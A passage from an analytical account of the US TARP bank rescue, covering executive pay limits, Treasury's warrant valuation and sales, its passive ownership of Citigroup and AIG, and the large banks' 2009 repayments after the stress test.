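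Others disagreed. Rose Marie Orens, a pay consultant, told the Congressional Oversight Panel that TARP firms had thought it virtually impossible to recruit at the highest levels. Yet General Motors hired a finance chief in December 2009 for $6.2 million and a chief executive in September 2010 for $9 million. Feinberg approved both packages, so the firm could recruit top executives, though at a high price. The new chief executive, Dan Akerson, complained by December 2010 that GM had begun to lose people. He later asked Treasury Secretary Geithner to release the company from the pay limits, but Treasury refused.

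Feinberg's rulings had less influence on firms he no longer supervised. Bank of America and Citigroup left his jurisdiction in December 2009 by repaying their exceptional assistance. Bank of America then dropped salary stock and raised several executives' cash salaries, saying the new levels were more competitive. Citigroup, however, voluntarily returned to paying its top employees salary stock in September 2010. The chief executives of AIG and General Motors told SIGTARP that they would abandon the Special Master's practices once they were free to.

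## What were the government's warrants worth, and what did banks pay for them?

A bank that repaid Treasury escaped the pay limits at once, but Treasury still held warrants, which gave it the right to buy the bank's shares at a fixed price for ten years. The bank could buy these back at "fair market value", which had to be estimated because no comparable ten-year rights traded on any market. The first small banks to do so paid about two thirds of what the Congressional Oversight Panel thought their warrants were worth. Larger banks paid much closer to the estimates, and by the end of 2010 Treasury had raised more than $8.1 billion from warrants. Treasury made a profit on the bank investments overall, though probably less than a private investor would have demanded for the same risk.

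### How the contract sized the warrants

EESA required the warrants to give taxpayers "reasonable participation" in any rise in a bank's share price. Senator Jack Reed and other congressional negotiators had forced the warrants on Paulson, according to *The Written Testimony of Dr. Linus Wilson* (2010). Wilson, a finance professor at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, wrote a series of papers on the warrants.

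Goldman Sachs shows how the formula worked. It received $10 billion, and its shares had averaged $122.90 over the 20 trading days before Treasury gave preliminary approval. The warrants let Treasury buy shares worth 15% of the investment, or $1.5 billion, at that average price. That came to 12,205,045 shares, which U.S. Treasury's *Warrant Disposition Report* confirms. When Goldman agreed to buy back the warrants in July 2009, its shares traded at $159.80. Treasury could have bought the shares from Goldman and resold them for a gain of $36.90 each, or about $450 million in total.

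The exercise price greatly affected what the warrants were worth. Bank of America's first $25 billion, which included the money meant for Merrill Lynch, came with warrants to buy shares at $30.79 each. By its second rescue in January 2009, the shares had fallen so far that the exercise price was only $13.30. The second set of warrants covered stock worth 10% of Treasury's investment, but it sold for $1.26 billion in March 2010, while the first set brought $311 million, according to figures in *Statement of Kevin R. Puvalowski* (2010), testimony by SIGTARP's deputy head that includes the agency's audit of the sales.

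Thirty-eight banks raised enough new equity by the end of 2009 to cancel half of their warrants, as the contract allowed. State Street, which had received $2 billion, cut the number of shares its warrants covered from about 5.6 million to 2.8 million and bought back the remaining warrants for $60 million. In *Should Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley try to get half price*, Wilson calculated that those two banks could gain hundreds of millions of dollars in the same way, and would gain most by waiting until December. But a bank lost this right once it repaid, and both repaid in June without using it. They may have preferred to leave the program early, or not wanted to sell that much stock.

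An unlisted bank had no share price on which to base a warrant, so Treasury instead took the right to buy extra preferred stock worth 5% of its investment for one cent a share, and used it immediately. Centra Financial, for example, received $15 million but had to pay back $15.75 million. The extra stock also paid a 9% dividend from the start. Wilson compares this arrangement to the "points" that a mortgage lender adds to a loan. Treasury's gain was more certain than at a listed bank, but it would not grow if the bank prospered.

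### Pricing a ten-year option

In April 2009 the American Bankers Association lobbied Treasury to cancel the warrants, arguing that most were practically worthless because bank shares were trading below the exercise price. That would have been true if the warrants had been about to expire, but they had more than nine years left, and Wilson estimates they were worth $8.2 billion.

A warrant has value because its holder can profit if the share price rises and need not buy if it falls. Suppose a share costs $10 and a warrant lets its holder buy it for $10. If the share is equally likely to end up at $8 or $12, the warrant will pay either nothing or $2, an average of $1. If the share is equally likely to end up at $2 or $18, the average payment is $4. The average share price is $10 in both cases, but the wider swings make the warrant four times as valuable.

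Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the standard formula for pricing such rights in 1973:

> C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)
>
> d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ√T)
>
> d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

- **C** is the value of the right to buy one share.
- **S** is the current share price and **K** is the exercise price.
- **T** is the number of years until the right expires.
- **r** is the yearly interest rate on a safe investment, such as a Treasury bond.
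- **σ** is volatility, the standard deviation of the share's yearly returns.
- **N(d)** is the probability that a random number from a standard bell curve is less than d.

The first part of the formula is today's value of the shares the holder can expect to receive, and the second is today's value of what the holder can expect to pay for them.

The Congressional Oversight Panel's *TARP Repayments, Including the Repurchase of Stock Warrants* (2009) gives an example of a warrant with one year to run, a share price of $100, an exercise price of $150, an interest rate of 1% and volatility of 30%. The warrant is worth $1.59, which is the value of the expected shares ($12.14) minus the expected payment ($10.55). The same warrant is worth $10.91 if volatility is 60%, and less than three cents if volatility is below 15%.

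Most of the inputs for valuing a warrant can be looked up, but nobody knows how much a bank's share price will swing over the next ten years. The Congressional Oversight Panel valued all the warrants that Treasury held in July 2009 at $8.1 billion, after adjusting the pricing formula for dividends, which warrant holders do not receive, and for the new shares that a bank would have to issue. Changing only the assumed volatility of the share prices gave a low estimate of $4.7 billion and a high one of $12.3 billion. The estimates for Citigroup's warrants alone ranged from $70 million to $1.03 billion.

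### The first sale

Old National, an Indiana bank that had received $100 million, was the first to buy back its warrants. In May 2009 it paid $1.2 million for the warrants, which gave the government the right to buy 813,008 shares. Wilson's estimates of the warrants' value ranged from $1.5 million to $6.9 million, according to The Baseline Scenario's *Warrant Sales Could Cost Government $10 Billion* (2009). The panel estimated their value at $2.15 million.

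Much of the gap between the price and the panel's estimate came from how Treasury measured volatility. The panel calculated it from ten years of daily returns and got 34.12%. Treasury measured it over 60-day periods and averaged the results, which gave 27.5%. Averaging this way gives less weight to short periods of turmoil. If volatility is 20% for nine years and 80% for one, the simple average is 26%, but the standard deviation over all ten years is about 32%.

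With Treasury's inputs and an interest rate of 3.3%, the formula gives a value of about $1.6 million for Old National's warrants. Treasury also applied a "liquidity discount", because warrants in a small bank are hard to sell. This discount ranged from 15% to 35% in its early sales. A 25% discount would reduce the $1.6 million to the $1.2 million that Old National paid.

The panel questioned whether Treasury should have allowed any discount, since it could have held the warrants until they expired. But the contract promised banks a fair market price, and buyers pay less for something that is hard to resell. Treasury's volatility measure is harder to defend, because it would almost always produce a lower value than the usual method.

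Treasury sold its warrants for $1.48 a share, with more than nine years left to run. That week, investors were asking $1.35 for an option on the same shares that had a slightly lower exercise price and expired in seven months. The option traded too rarely for its price to be very reliable, but nine extra years should have been worth far more than 13 cents.

### How Treasury sold the rest

Treasury announced its full procedure for listed banks in June 2009:

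1. Within 15 days of repaying, the bank's board made an offer, relying on the opinion of an independent investment bank.
2. Treasury had ten days to reply. It collected price quotes from investors, valuations from outside firms and results from its own models, and an analyst used them to choose a "composite value". A committee then advised the Assistant Secretary whether to accept the bank's offer.
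3. If Treasury refused, the bank could negotiate and bid again.
4. Either side could call for an appraisal. Each would choose an appraiser, and if the two disagreed, they would choose a third and normally average the three valuations. The result bound Treasury, but the bank could still walk away.
5. If there was no deal, Treasury planned to auction the warrants.

No bank had used the appraisal by March 2010. Treasury had been in a weaker position for the first two sales, because officials read the words "shall liquidate" in ARRA as requiring them to sell a bank's warrants promptly after repayment. On 20 May 2009 Congress changed "shall" to "may", which gave Treasury more time to hold out for a better price.

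In July the panel reported on the first 11 warrant sales, all to small banks. The banks had paid $18.7 million, or 66% of the $28.2 million the panel estimated the warrants were worth. Sun Bancorp paid 38% of the estimate for its warrants, while FirstMerit paid 118%. Taxpayers had lost about $10 million, but the panel warned that selling all the warrants at the same discount could cost them $2.7 billion.

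Jeb Hensarling, a Republican congressman on the panel, replied that a model can produce only a "sticker price", which experienced buyers seldom pay. His objection was reasonable for small banks, whose shares trade thinly. The 11 sales also covered less than a quarter of one percent of the warrants by value, so they were poor evidence of what large banks would pay.

Large banks paid more. The table compares their first bids and final prices with the panel's estimates from early July. The comparison is rough because share prices moved in the meantime.

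| Bank | First bid | Panel's estimate | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $600 million | $940 million | $1,100 million |
| Morgan Stanley | $500 million | $870 million | $950 million |
| American Express | $230 million | $300 million | $340 million |
| Bank of New York Mellon | $79 million | $160 million | $136 million |
| JPMorgan Chase | $826 million | $1,020 million | $950 million (auction) |
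| Capital One | $47 million | $140 million | $149 million (auction) |

Goldman paid more for its warrants than any estimate Treasury had considered, and *Goldman Really Did Overpay for Its TARP Warrants* (Marron, 2010) praised Treasury's bargaining as a result. The panel later calculated that warrants from the 25 institutions after the first 11 had brought in $4 billion, more than 92% of its estimates.

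Wilson credits pressure from Congress for the higher prices, and Goldman announced its deal on the day of the first hearing on the sales. The pressure probably helped, but higher prices were also to be expected because Treasury applied no liquidity discount to large banks, whose shares trade heavily, and no longer had to sell quickly.

### Uneven negotiations

SIGTARP's May 2010 audit covered 33 negotiated sales. The bank paid Treasury's composite value or more in 20 of them and slightly less in nine. This is a respectable record measured against Treasury's own estimates, but the comparison does not show whether those estimates were too low.

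SIGTARP was more critical of how officials had negotiated. Officials kept no record of their conversations with banks and had no rules on how much to reveal. Old National learned Treasury's range of values after bidding less than half the composite value. American Express bid $260 million, $20 million below the composite value, and was told almost nothing. It then offered $340 million, $60 million more than Treasury thought the warrants were worth.

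Treasury did not always get a higher price by withholding guidance. JPMorgan Chase also got no guidance, declined to bid again and let its warrants go to auction, where they sold for about $50 million less than the composite value. Treasury's committee first approved Morgan Stanley's offer of $900 million. The Assistant Secretary asked the committee to reconsider because the share price had risen, and then telephoned the bank, which raised its offer by $50 million. Treasury had no notes of the call. He told SIGTARP that he would not have named a price, but an internal Morgan Stanley email says that the bank understood it had to bid $950 million or face an auction. Puvalowski told Congress that a short telephone call could be worth tens of millions of dollars.

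In *Anchoring bias in the TARP warrant negotiations* (2012), Wilson reports that banks that opened with lower bids paid significantly less for their warrants, relative to outside estimates of the warrants' value. Larger banks paid more. Wilson suspects anchoring, the tendency of a first number to influence later judgments even when it is unreasonable. It may also be that the estimates were too high for some banks' warrants, and those banks bid low for that reason. Their bids and final prices would then both be low without any bias at Treasury.

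An auction avoids the problem, because a low bid from the bank cannot hold down the price if other buyers bid more. Treasury announced a minimum price, set a secret reserve, and let investors say how many warrants they wanted at each price. All the winners paid the same price, the price at which all the warrants sold. After fees, the first three auctions, in December 2009, raised $217 million more than the banks had offered. JPMorgan's was the largest warrant auction in US history, according to Wilson's *The biggest warrant auction in U.S. history*. The previous record was $311 million, for the warrants the government received for guaranteeing Chrysler's loans.

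The auctions did not account for all of the extra $217 million, since JPMorgan's and Capital One's shares had risen after the banks made their bids. But the auctions also gave Treasury and the banks their first market prices for long-term bank warrants. Fortune's *No Morgan Stanley handout, Treasury says* (2010) reports that when Wilson questioned the Morgan Stanley sale, Treasury answered that even his lowest estimates had been too high in each of the first three auctions. Fortune's writer added that Wilson's figures for Goldman and Bank of America had been close to the actual payments.

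### Did taxpayers earn a fair return?

By the end of 2010, Treasury had raised $3.1 billion by selling warrants back to banks and $5 billion by auctioning them. For banks that left early, the warrants earned Treasury more than the dividends did. Its return on the 34 listed banks whose warrants it had sold by the end of 2009 was 8.8%, of which 5.7 percentage points came from warrants. Goldman paid about $320 million in dividends before it repaid Treasury, less than a third of what it paid for its warrants.

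The Capital Purchase Program as a whole had brought in $226.7 billion by February 2016, almost $22 billion more than Treasury had paid out, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2016). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.)

Flanagan and Purnanandam (2020), in *Did Banks Pay Fair Returns to Taxpayers*, apply a stricter test, comparing Treasury's return with what investors earned on securities of similar risk. If Treasury invests $100 in a bank and gets back $111, while a private investor taking the same risk gets back $130, taxpayers have made $11 but given the bank a $19 subsidy. Flanagan and Purnanandam find that banks paid considerably less than a fair return by this measure. The riskiest banks received the largest subsidies because Treasury charged all banks much the same. Later changes to the contracts gave banks further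 concessions. The study appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, and *TARP Subsidy Bank Dataset* gives a subsidy estimate for every bank in its sample.

Calomiris and Khan also think the usual accounts understate the cost, because Treasury gave some of its help as implicit options, which those accounts do not fully price.

Richard Neiman, New York's banking regulator and a member of the Congressional Oversight Panel, argued that any fair assessment must include the value of stabilising the financial system. Private investors did not buy bank shares for that purpose, so Treasury's return should not be judged only against theirs. But those investors did well partly because the government had rescued the banks, and Congress had required warrants so that taxpayers would share in such gains.

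The size of their share depended mostly on the 15% formula, which Treasury had chosen in October 2008. If Treasury's Goldman warrants had covered stock worth its whole investment, as Buffett's did, it would have received $7.3 billion from Goldman alone instead of $1.1 billion, at the price Goldman paid per warrant. The true figure would have been lower because more warrants would have diluted the shares, and Goldman might have refused such terms. Even so, the $6.2 billion difference is more than twice the $2.7 billion that the panel feared Treasury might lose by selling all its warrants too cheaply.

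## How did Treasury act as a shareholder?

The warrants let Treasury share in the banks' recovery but gave it no say in running them, and Treasury did not want one. The stock it bought carried almost no voting rights. When a share swap in 2009 made it Citigroup's largest shareholder, with about a third of the common stock, it appointed no directors and promised to use its own judgement on only a few kinds of vote. It sold the last of those shares in December 2010 at a profit. A separate trust voted the government's much larger stake in AIG. Treasury intervened far more at the carmakers, where it chose directors and had a chief executive replaced, but it stepped back once the companies left bankruptcy.

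### Stock without votes

Treasury may have chosen non-voting stock for fear of putting off healthy banks. It may also have thought that it should use any power over the banks as a regulator, not as an investor. Timothy Massad, a lawyer who later ran TARP, suggested this second reason in a legal analysis that InvestmentNews' *Watchdog* describes.

Patrick Finnegan of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, argued in the same article that Treasury had given up valuable influence. With voting rights, it might have cut dividends, blocked acquisitions, encouraged lending and controlled more tightly how banks used their capital. Darrell Pierce, a lawyer, pointed out that the government still had substantial powers as the banks' regulator.

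Regulators did use those powers. GAO's *Financial Assistance* (2010) reports that executives at Bank of America, Citigroup and GMAC said Treasury had no part in their daily operations but that bank examinations had become more intense. The executives attributed this to the crisis, not to TARP. Regulators had also directed the banks to assess whether their senior managers were qualified. But these powers belonged mostly to the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which are independent of Treasury. The powers also exist mainly to keep banks safe, so they were of little use for getting a bank to lend more.

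Treasury also had some informal influence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, noted that Treasury could sway a company by agreeing or refusing to waive TARP's conditions. A bank that hoped for a waiver had a reason to keep Treasury happy, whether or not Treasury could vote.

### The 2009 principles

By the spring of 2009 the government expected to own large amounts of common stock, and the Obama administration published four rules for managing it:

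- Treasury would be a "reluctant shareholder" and sell as soon as practical.
- It could set conditions up front, including a restructuring or a new board.
- It would then stay out of day-to-day management, and no government employee would join a company's board or staff.
- It would vote only on core matters, such as the election of directors and major transactions.

The rule on up-front conditions left Treasury wide discretion. In March 2009 its auto team asked that General Motors' chief executive, Rick Wagoner, be replaced, because it thought the company's leaders were resisting change. Treasury also told GM to sell fewer brands and Chrysler to build better cars. It began its hands-off policy only when the two companies emerged from bankruptcy.

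GAO counted the directors at each company in mid-2010. Bank of America had repaid Treasury by then.

| Company | Government's share of common stock | Directors | New since November 2008 | Chosen by the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 79.8% (through a trust, if converted) | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| General Motors | 60.8% | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| GMAC | 56.3% | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Citigroup | 21.4% | 15 | 8 | 0 |
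| Chrysler | 9.9% | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Bank of America | None | 13 | 10 | 0 |

Treasury's influence depended on its contracts rather than the size of its stake. Its agreements with GM, Chrysler and GMAC gave it the right to name directors, and it chose a third of Chrysler's board with less than 10% of the stock. At Citigroup its stake was more than twice as large, but it could only vote on the candidates and chose none of the directors. Treasury used its power at GM with some restraint, since five of its ten choices had sat on the old company's board.

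### How Treasury came to own a third of Citigroup

Citigroup's shares fell to about $1 in March 2009. The bank had plenty of preferred stock, but investors wanted more of its capital to be common stock. Citigroup therefore asked Treasury to exchange its original $25 billion of preferred stock for common stock, alongside private investors making the same swap.

The exchange brought in no new money. A bank with $3 of common stock and $5 of preferred has $8 of capital, and it still has $8 if all the preferred becomes common. But its common stock, which takes the first losses, grows from $3 to $8, and the bank no longer owes a fixed dividend on the converted $5.

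Treasury and Citigroup signed the agreement on 9 June 2009 and set the price at $3.25 a share. For its $25 billion, Treasury received 7,692,307,692 shares, or 33.6% of the company. Treasury also swapped the preferred stock from Citigroup's second rescue for trust preferred securities, and Citigroup bought back $20 billion of those securities in December.

To get voting shares in Citigroup, Treasury gave up its fixed dividend and its priority over common shareholders if the bank failed. At the March low of $1.02 a share, those shares would have been worth $7.8 billion.

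Damon Silvers, the Congressional Oversight Panel member who had challenged Feinberg over the pay review, doubted that the swap had fixed anything. In *Additional Views*, Silvers (2010) pointed out that Citigroup's Tier 1 capital ratio was 11.92% at the end of 2008, when people generally regarded the bank as "the walking dead". A year later, after its December repayment, the ratio was about 11.0%, yet regulators considered the bank healthy enough to leave the Special Master's control. The obvious explanation is that Citigroup had much more common stock than before, which the Tier 1 ratio didn't show because it also counts preferred stock. Silvers accepted this but found it odd to judge banks by their common stock when TARP had spent so much on preferred.

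### How Treasury voted its Citigroup shares

Treasury agreed to vote its shares using its own judgement on four matters: electing or removing directors, major transactions such as mergers, issues of new voting shares, and changes to the company's charter or bylaws. On everything else, it would vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders. If they split 60% to 40%, Treasury split its votes the same way, so its votes did not change the result.

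ARRA's annual vote on executive pay was not among the four matters, so even on that Treasury would have voted as the other shareholders did. It kept more control over pay through the law. When Treasury agreed to the exchange, it insisted that Citigroup remain under ARRA's general pay limits to keep that leverage, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Exiting TARP and Unwinding Its Impact on the Financial Markets* (2010).

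Treasury could affect a company's business even as a passive shareholder. In 2009 Citigroup sold Phibro, a commodity-trading firm and one of its few consistently profitable units, for about $250 million. Phibro's head trader was due about $100 million under an old contract, and newspapers attributed the cheap sale to government pressure. The panel saw the sale as evidence of the government's influence over companies in TARP. If so, the influence came from the dispute over pay rather than from Treasury's votes.

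### Selling the shares

Treasury first planned to sell up to $5 billion of its Citigroup stock in December 2009, when the bank was selling new shares to pay for its exit from the second rescue. But the new shares sold for only $3.15 each, ten cents less than Treasury had paid, so Treasury did not sell. The Congressional Oversight Panel wrote that this avoided a loss of $770 million, but that figure counts ten cents on every share Treasury owned. A $5 billion sale would have lost about $160 million.

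Citigroup's share sale reduced Treasury's stake to 27% by increasing the total number of shares. Treasury also promised not to sell any of its shares until 16 March 2010. Press reports suggested that some investors had refused to buy the new shares without such a promise because they feared the government would flood the market with its own. The fear was reasonable, since Treasury's holding equalled about 16 days of all trading in Citigroup shares.

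Treasury then sold its Citigroup shares gradually. It had 6.2 billion left by late May 2010 and sold the final 2.4 billion in December for $10.5 billion, about a third more per share than it had paid. The Financial Stability Oversight Board's *Quarterly Report to Congress* (2011) puts the gain on the original $25 billion at $6.46 billion. (The board consisted of senior officials, including Bernanke and Geithner.) Treasury reported a gain of $12.3 billion on the full $45 billion it had invested in Citigroup.

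If Treasury had kept the preferred stock for those 17 months and then got its $25 billion back, it would have earned about $1.8 billion in dividends. The exchange therefore paid off well, but mostly because Citigroup's shares recovered, which nobody could count on in 2009.

The government also used its tax rules to help the sale. A company that has lost money can usually set its losses against later profits and pay less tax, but the law restricts this after a large change in ownership. Treasury's sale could have counted as such a change and cost Citigroup a valuable tax benefit. The Internal Revenue Service, which is part of Treasury, issued guidance that let the bank keep the benefit. The reported gains do not account for any tax revenue lost this way.

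When selling assets, Treasury said it aimed to keep the financial system stable, keep individual firms stable and get a good return. The panel complained that these aims were so broad that they could justify almost any decision. Treasury's handling of Citigroup supports that complaint. It could defend refusing to sell at $3.15 as protecting the taxpayer's return, and promising not to sell for 90 days as helping Citigroup. If it had sold at a loss in December, it could have defended that too, as a quick exit by a reluctant shareholder.

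### The trust that held AIG

The government's stake in AIG came from the Federal Reserve's $85 billion loan of September 2008, not from TARP. Under the loan's terms, AIG issued preferred stock that carried 77.9% of the votes and could convert into common stock. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York did not want to vote this stock itself, because controlling the world's largest insurer might conflict with its work on monetary policy and bank supervision. It therefore created a trust in January 2009 and appointed three trustees after consulting Treasury. They were Jill Considine, who had chaired a company that settles securities trades; Chester Feldberg, a former chairman of Barclays Americas; and Douglas Foshee, the head of a gas pipeline company.

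The trustees could elect and remove AIG's directors and plan the sale of the stock, subject to the New York Fed's approval. They could not be employees of Treasury or the New York Fed, and Treasury could not give them orders. Under the agreement, they were to stay out of daily management and to act "in or not opposed to the best interests of Treasury". The New York Fed could dismiss a trustee only for criminal conduct, untrustworthiness or neglect of duty.

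In practice, the trustees worked mainly through AIG's board. They helped recruit at least five new directors and met Robert Benmosche before he became chief executive in August 2009. They told GAO that they had urged the board to choose the best-qualified candidate but left the decision to the directors. The government had been much more direct in September 2008, before the trust existed, when it asked for the appointment of Benmosche's predecessor, Edward Liddy.

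The trust separated the government from AIG less than it appeared to. The New York Fed, as AIG's lender, sent observers to board meetings, and Treasury's staff attended board committee meetings and commented on major decisions. Gerry Connolly, a Democratic congressman, questioned whether the trustees were independent enough of the Fed. Edolphus Towns, who chaired the House Oversight Committee, told the trustees it was unclear what they did.

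The Congressional Oversight Panel summarises testimony by J.W. Verret, a law professor at George Mason University, who said that the trustees should have had a duty to maximise the value of the stake and should have served taxpayers instead of Treasury. He also feared that the agreement let them profit personally from business opportunities that belonged to AIG. His objection about value is debatable, since trustees whose only duty was to maximise it might have sold when it suited the government's accounts but destabilised the insurer.

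In GAO's view, a trust reduces conflicts of interest and political pressure, but it also takes control, and much of the accountability, away from the government. Treasury could not easily have used a trust for Citigroup, because it read EESA as forbidding it to put TARP assets in one. The AIG trust lasted until a restructuring in January 2011, when Treasury took over the trust's stake as 563 million common shares.

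### Should the government have been a more active owner?

Critics of passive ownership argue that taxpayers took on the risks of ownership without getting control. Duchin and Sosyura found that banks approved for TARP went on to make riskier loans, and a voting shareholder might have objected. At GM, Treasury showed that it could replace leaders it considered inadequate.

Owning common stock gives a government little financial reason to restrain a bank's risk-taking, since shareholders in a heavily indebted bank can profit from taking large risks. To restrain Citigroup, Treasury would have had to vote against its interests as a shareholder, on behalf of the public. That may be the right thing for a government to do, but it would not have been the "commercial" ownership the administration had promised.

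Those who defended Treasury's passive approach worried more about political pressure. Members of Congress contacted Treasury about plans to close car dealerships, and GAO expected such pressure to last as long as Treasury owned shares in the carmakers. Most of the experts GAO interviewed wanted Treasury to resist it and behave like a commercial investor, although one thought the value of saved jobs should count as part of the return.

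The government did direct some of GMAC's lending. Of the $7.5 billion that Treasury invested there in May 2009, $4 billion was for loans to Chrysler's dealers and customers. Chrysler could not survive if nobody could finance its cars, but the arrangement also committed one rescued company to supporting another. GMAC later failed to raise the private capital that regulators required and had to return to Treasury for more, though it is impossible to say how much the Chrysler lending contributed.

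Private investors also have legal reasons to be wary of a government that controls a company. In most large American companies, a controlling shareholder has a duty not to exploit the others, who can sue if it does. *Treasury Inc* (Verret 2009) discusses how sovereign immunity, the rule that people cannot sue the government without its consent, complicates such suits when the government is the controlling shareholder. Investors who cannot rely on the courts will probably pay less for the shares. Citigroup's share sale in December 2009 offers some support for the passive approach. The bank raised more than $20 billion from investors while Treasury was its largest shareholder, although at a price about 20% below its target.

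Britain tried a middle course. In November 2008 it set up UK Financial Investments, a company owned by the British Treasury, to manage its bank shares commercially and at arm's length from ministers. The company was more willing than the US Treasury to use its votes, and in April 2009 it voted against Royal Bank of Scotland's pay report in protest at the former chief executive's pension. Ministers also bargained directly with the banks. That year RBS promised £25 billion of extra lending and Lloyds £14 billion in return for government insurance against losses on their bad assets.

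The arm's-length company did not prevent political pressure on the banks. In January 2012 RBS's chief executive, Stephen Hester, gave up a bonus of nearly £1 million as the opposition prepared to force a vote on it in Parliament. Britain also took far longer than Treasury to sell its shares, selling the last of its Lloyds stake in 2017 and the last of its stake in RBS, by then called NatWest, in May 2025. It lost about £10 billion on RBS. But RBS was in terrible condition and the government had paid much more for its shares than they were later worth, so the slow sale and the loss are weak evidence against active ownership.

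Treasury had more power to set conditions before it became a shareholder than its votes gave it afterward. Citigroup had asked for the 2009 exchange, and the administration's principles allowed conditions up front, so Treasury could have demanded the right to name directors. It did so at Chrysler, in an agreement dated one day after Citigroup's. Treasury probably treated the two differently because Chrysler was bankrupt and Treasury could credibly have let the company fail. Threatening to refuse Citigroup's request would have frightened the investors the exchange was meant to reassure.

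## How did the largest banks leave TARP so quickly?

In February 2009 Congress dropped the three-year wait for repayment, and Treasury then encouraged the largest banks to leave. Regulators' main condition was that a bank first sell new common stock. Nine large banks did so and repaid in June 2009. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Citigroup followed in December, after the Federal Reserve relaxed a rule it had written only weeks before. Citigroup escaped the Special Master's control over its pay even though Treasury was still its largest shareholder.

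### The right to repay

Congress tightened the pay limits in ARRA, but the same law made them easier to escape. It required Treasury to let any recipient repay, no matter how recently it had received the money or where it got the funds to repay. Treasury only had to consult the bank's regulator first.

On its face, this also ended the contract's requirement that a bank leaving early replace Treasury's capital with money from new investors. But regulators could reimpose the requirement, because Federal Reserve rules could require approval for a redemption that cut a bank holding company's net worth by 10% or more. *Throwing Off the TARP* (2009), written by lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, predicted that strong banks might repay from whatever cash they had, while weaker ones might have to sell new stock, much as the contract had required.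 In fact, the Fed made even the strongest of the large banks sell new stock.

When ARRA passed, no agency had decided how to judge a request to leave TARP, and a few banks asked within weeks. In April, Geithner said the "ultimate test" would be whether a repayment reduced the credit available to the economy, which is hard to determine for a single bank. The largest banks had to wait for the stress test to get an answer.

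### What the stress test measured

Between February and April 2009, regulators tested the 19 bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held two thirds of US banking assets. Each firm estimated its losses and revenues for the next two years under two scenarios, the consensus forecast and a longer, deeper recession. Even in the deeper recession, a firm had to finish 2010 with Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets and common equity of at least 4%.

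Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, $6 billion of common equity and $5 billion of preferred stock. In the deep recession it would lose $9 billion on its loans and earn $6 billion to offset part of the loss. Its common equity would fall to $3 billion, $1 billion short of the 4% target. Its Tier 1 capital, which includes the preferred stock, would still be $8 billion, well above the 6% target. Another preferred investment from Treasury would not help this bank, because it needs more common equity.

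On 7 May regulators announced that ten of the 19 firms tested were short of capital by a combined $74.6 billion, nearly all of it common equity. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion, Wells Fargo $13.7 billion and the car finance company GMAC $11.5 billion. Citigroup needed only $5.5 billion, because regulators counted an exchange of preferred for common stock that it had announced but not completed. The ten firms had until 9 November to close the gap by selling stock, converting preferred stock or selling assets. All did so except GMAC, which went back to Treasury for more capital.

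In October 2008 officials put strong and weak banks into TARP together so that investors could not use participation to tell them apart. The stress test later showed publicly which banks were stronger and gave those banks a way to leave first.

### The exits of June 2009

On 1 June the Federal Reserve published its conditions for repayment. A firm had to stay above the stress-test targets after repaying. It had to issue debt with a term of more than five years, without the FDIC guarantee that had supported bank debt since the previous autumn. It had to show that it had access to the stock market, which a senior Fed official told SIGTARP meant selling new common stock. To decide how much stock a firm had to sell, the Fed subtracted the TARP money from the firm's stress-test projections and looked at what was left.

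The eight TARP banks that had passed the stress test repaid on 17 June, along with Morgan Stanley, which had quickly closed its $1.8 billion capital gap. Together the nine returned $66.7 billion. Northern Trust, which was too small for the test, repaid the same day and brought the total to about $68 billion. Treasury had published its detailed pay rules two days earlier.

| Bank | TARP money repaid | New common stock sold | Stock sold per dollar repaid |
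|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | $25.0 billion | $5.8 billion | $0.23 |
| Goldman Sachs | $10.0 billion | $5.8 billion | $0.58 |
| Morgan Stanley | $10.0 billion | $7.0 billion | $0.70 |
| U.S. Bancorp | $6.6 billion | $2.8 billion | $0.42 |
| Capital One | $3.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.42 |
| American Express | $3.4 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.15 |
| BB&T | $3.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.55 |
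| Bank of New York Mellon | $3.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.47 |
| State Street | $2.0 billion | $2.3 billion | $1.15 |

The nine banks sold $28.8 billion of stock, or about 43 cents for each dollar they repaid. They therefore left with less total capital but more common equity, the kind that investors trusted. By the Fed's projections for 2010, their average Tier 1 ratio fell from 11.06% to 9.91%, while their average common equity ratio rose from 6.57% to 7.90%.

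Other regulators had little involvement in these decisions. The Fed did not consult the agency that supervised American Express's largest subsidiary, which an official there attributed to an oversight.

### The 1-for-2 rule

Eight stress-tested banks remained in the Capital Purchase Program. By early September, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were telling reporters they planned to repay. Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor in charge of bank supervision, thought the June conditions were too weak for banks that had failed the stress test, even if they had since raised the missing capital.

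On 3 November the Fed privately sent the eight banks new guidance that gave them two ways to leave TARP. A bank could wait while supervisors reviewed its long-term capital plan, which Bank of America understood could take up to four months. Or it could leave sooner by selling at least $1 of new common stock for every $2 of TARP money it repaid. The Fed set the requirement at this level because it would make the remaining banks' capital ratios roughly match those of the banks that had left in June. One Fed official called it "consistent with what we did for the first nine". The requirement was slightly stricter than the average for those nine banks, and five of them, including JPMorgan, would have failed it.

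The guidance was a compromise between agencies with different worries. The FDIC insured the banks' deposits and had guaranteed much of their debt, so it would bear heavy losses if one of them failed after leaving TARP. Its chairman, Sheila Bair, wanted $1 of new stock for every $1 repaid and reluctantly accepted $1 for every $2 as a minimum. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, feared that a bank would try to sell more stock than investors would buy. Bair remembered a specific agreement that only newly issued stock would count, but John Dugan, who ran the OCC, did not.

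Treasury also took part, although its officials repeatedly told Congress that regulators decided when a bank could repay. It sent the Fed its own analysis, which produced a similar ratio, and Geithner hosted at least two meetings to settle the guidance. Formally, both the Fed and Treasury had to agree to a repayment. Tarullo compared this to a lock with two keys, with Treasury's turning automatically after the Fed's.

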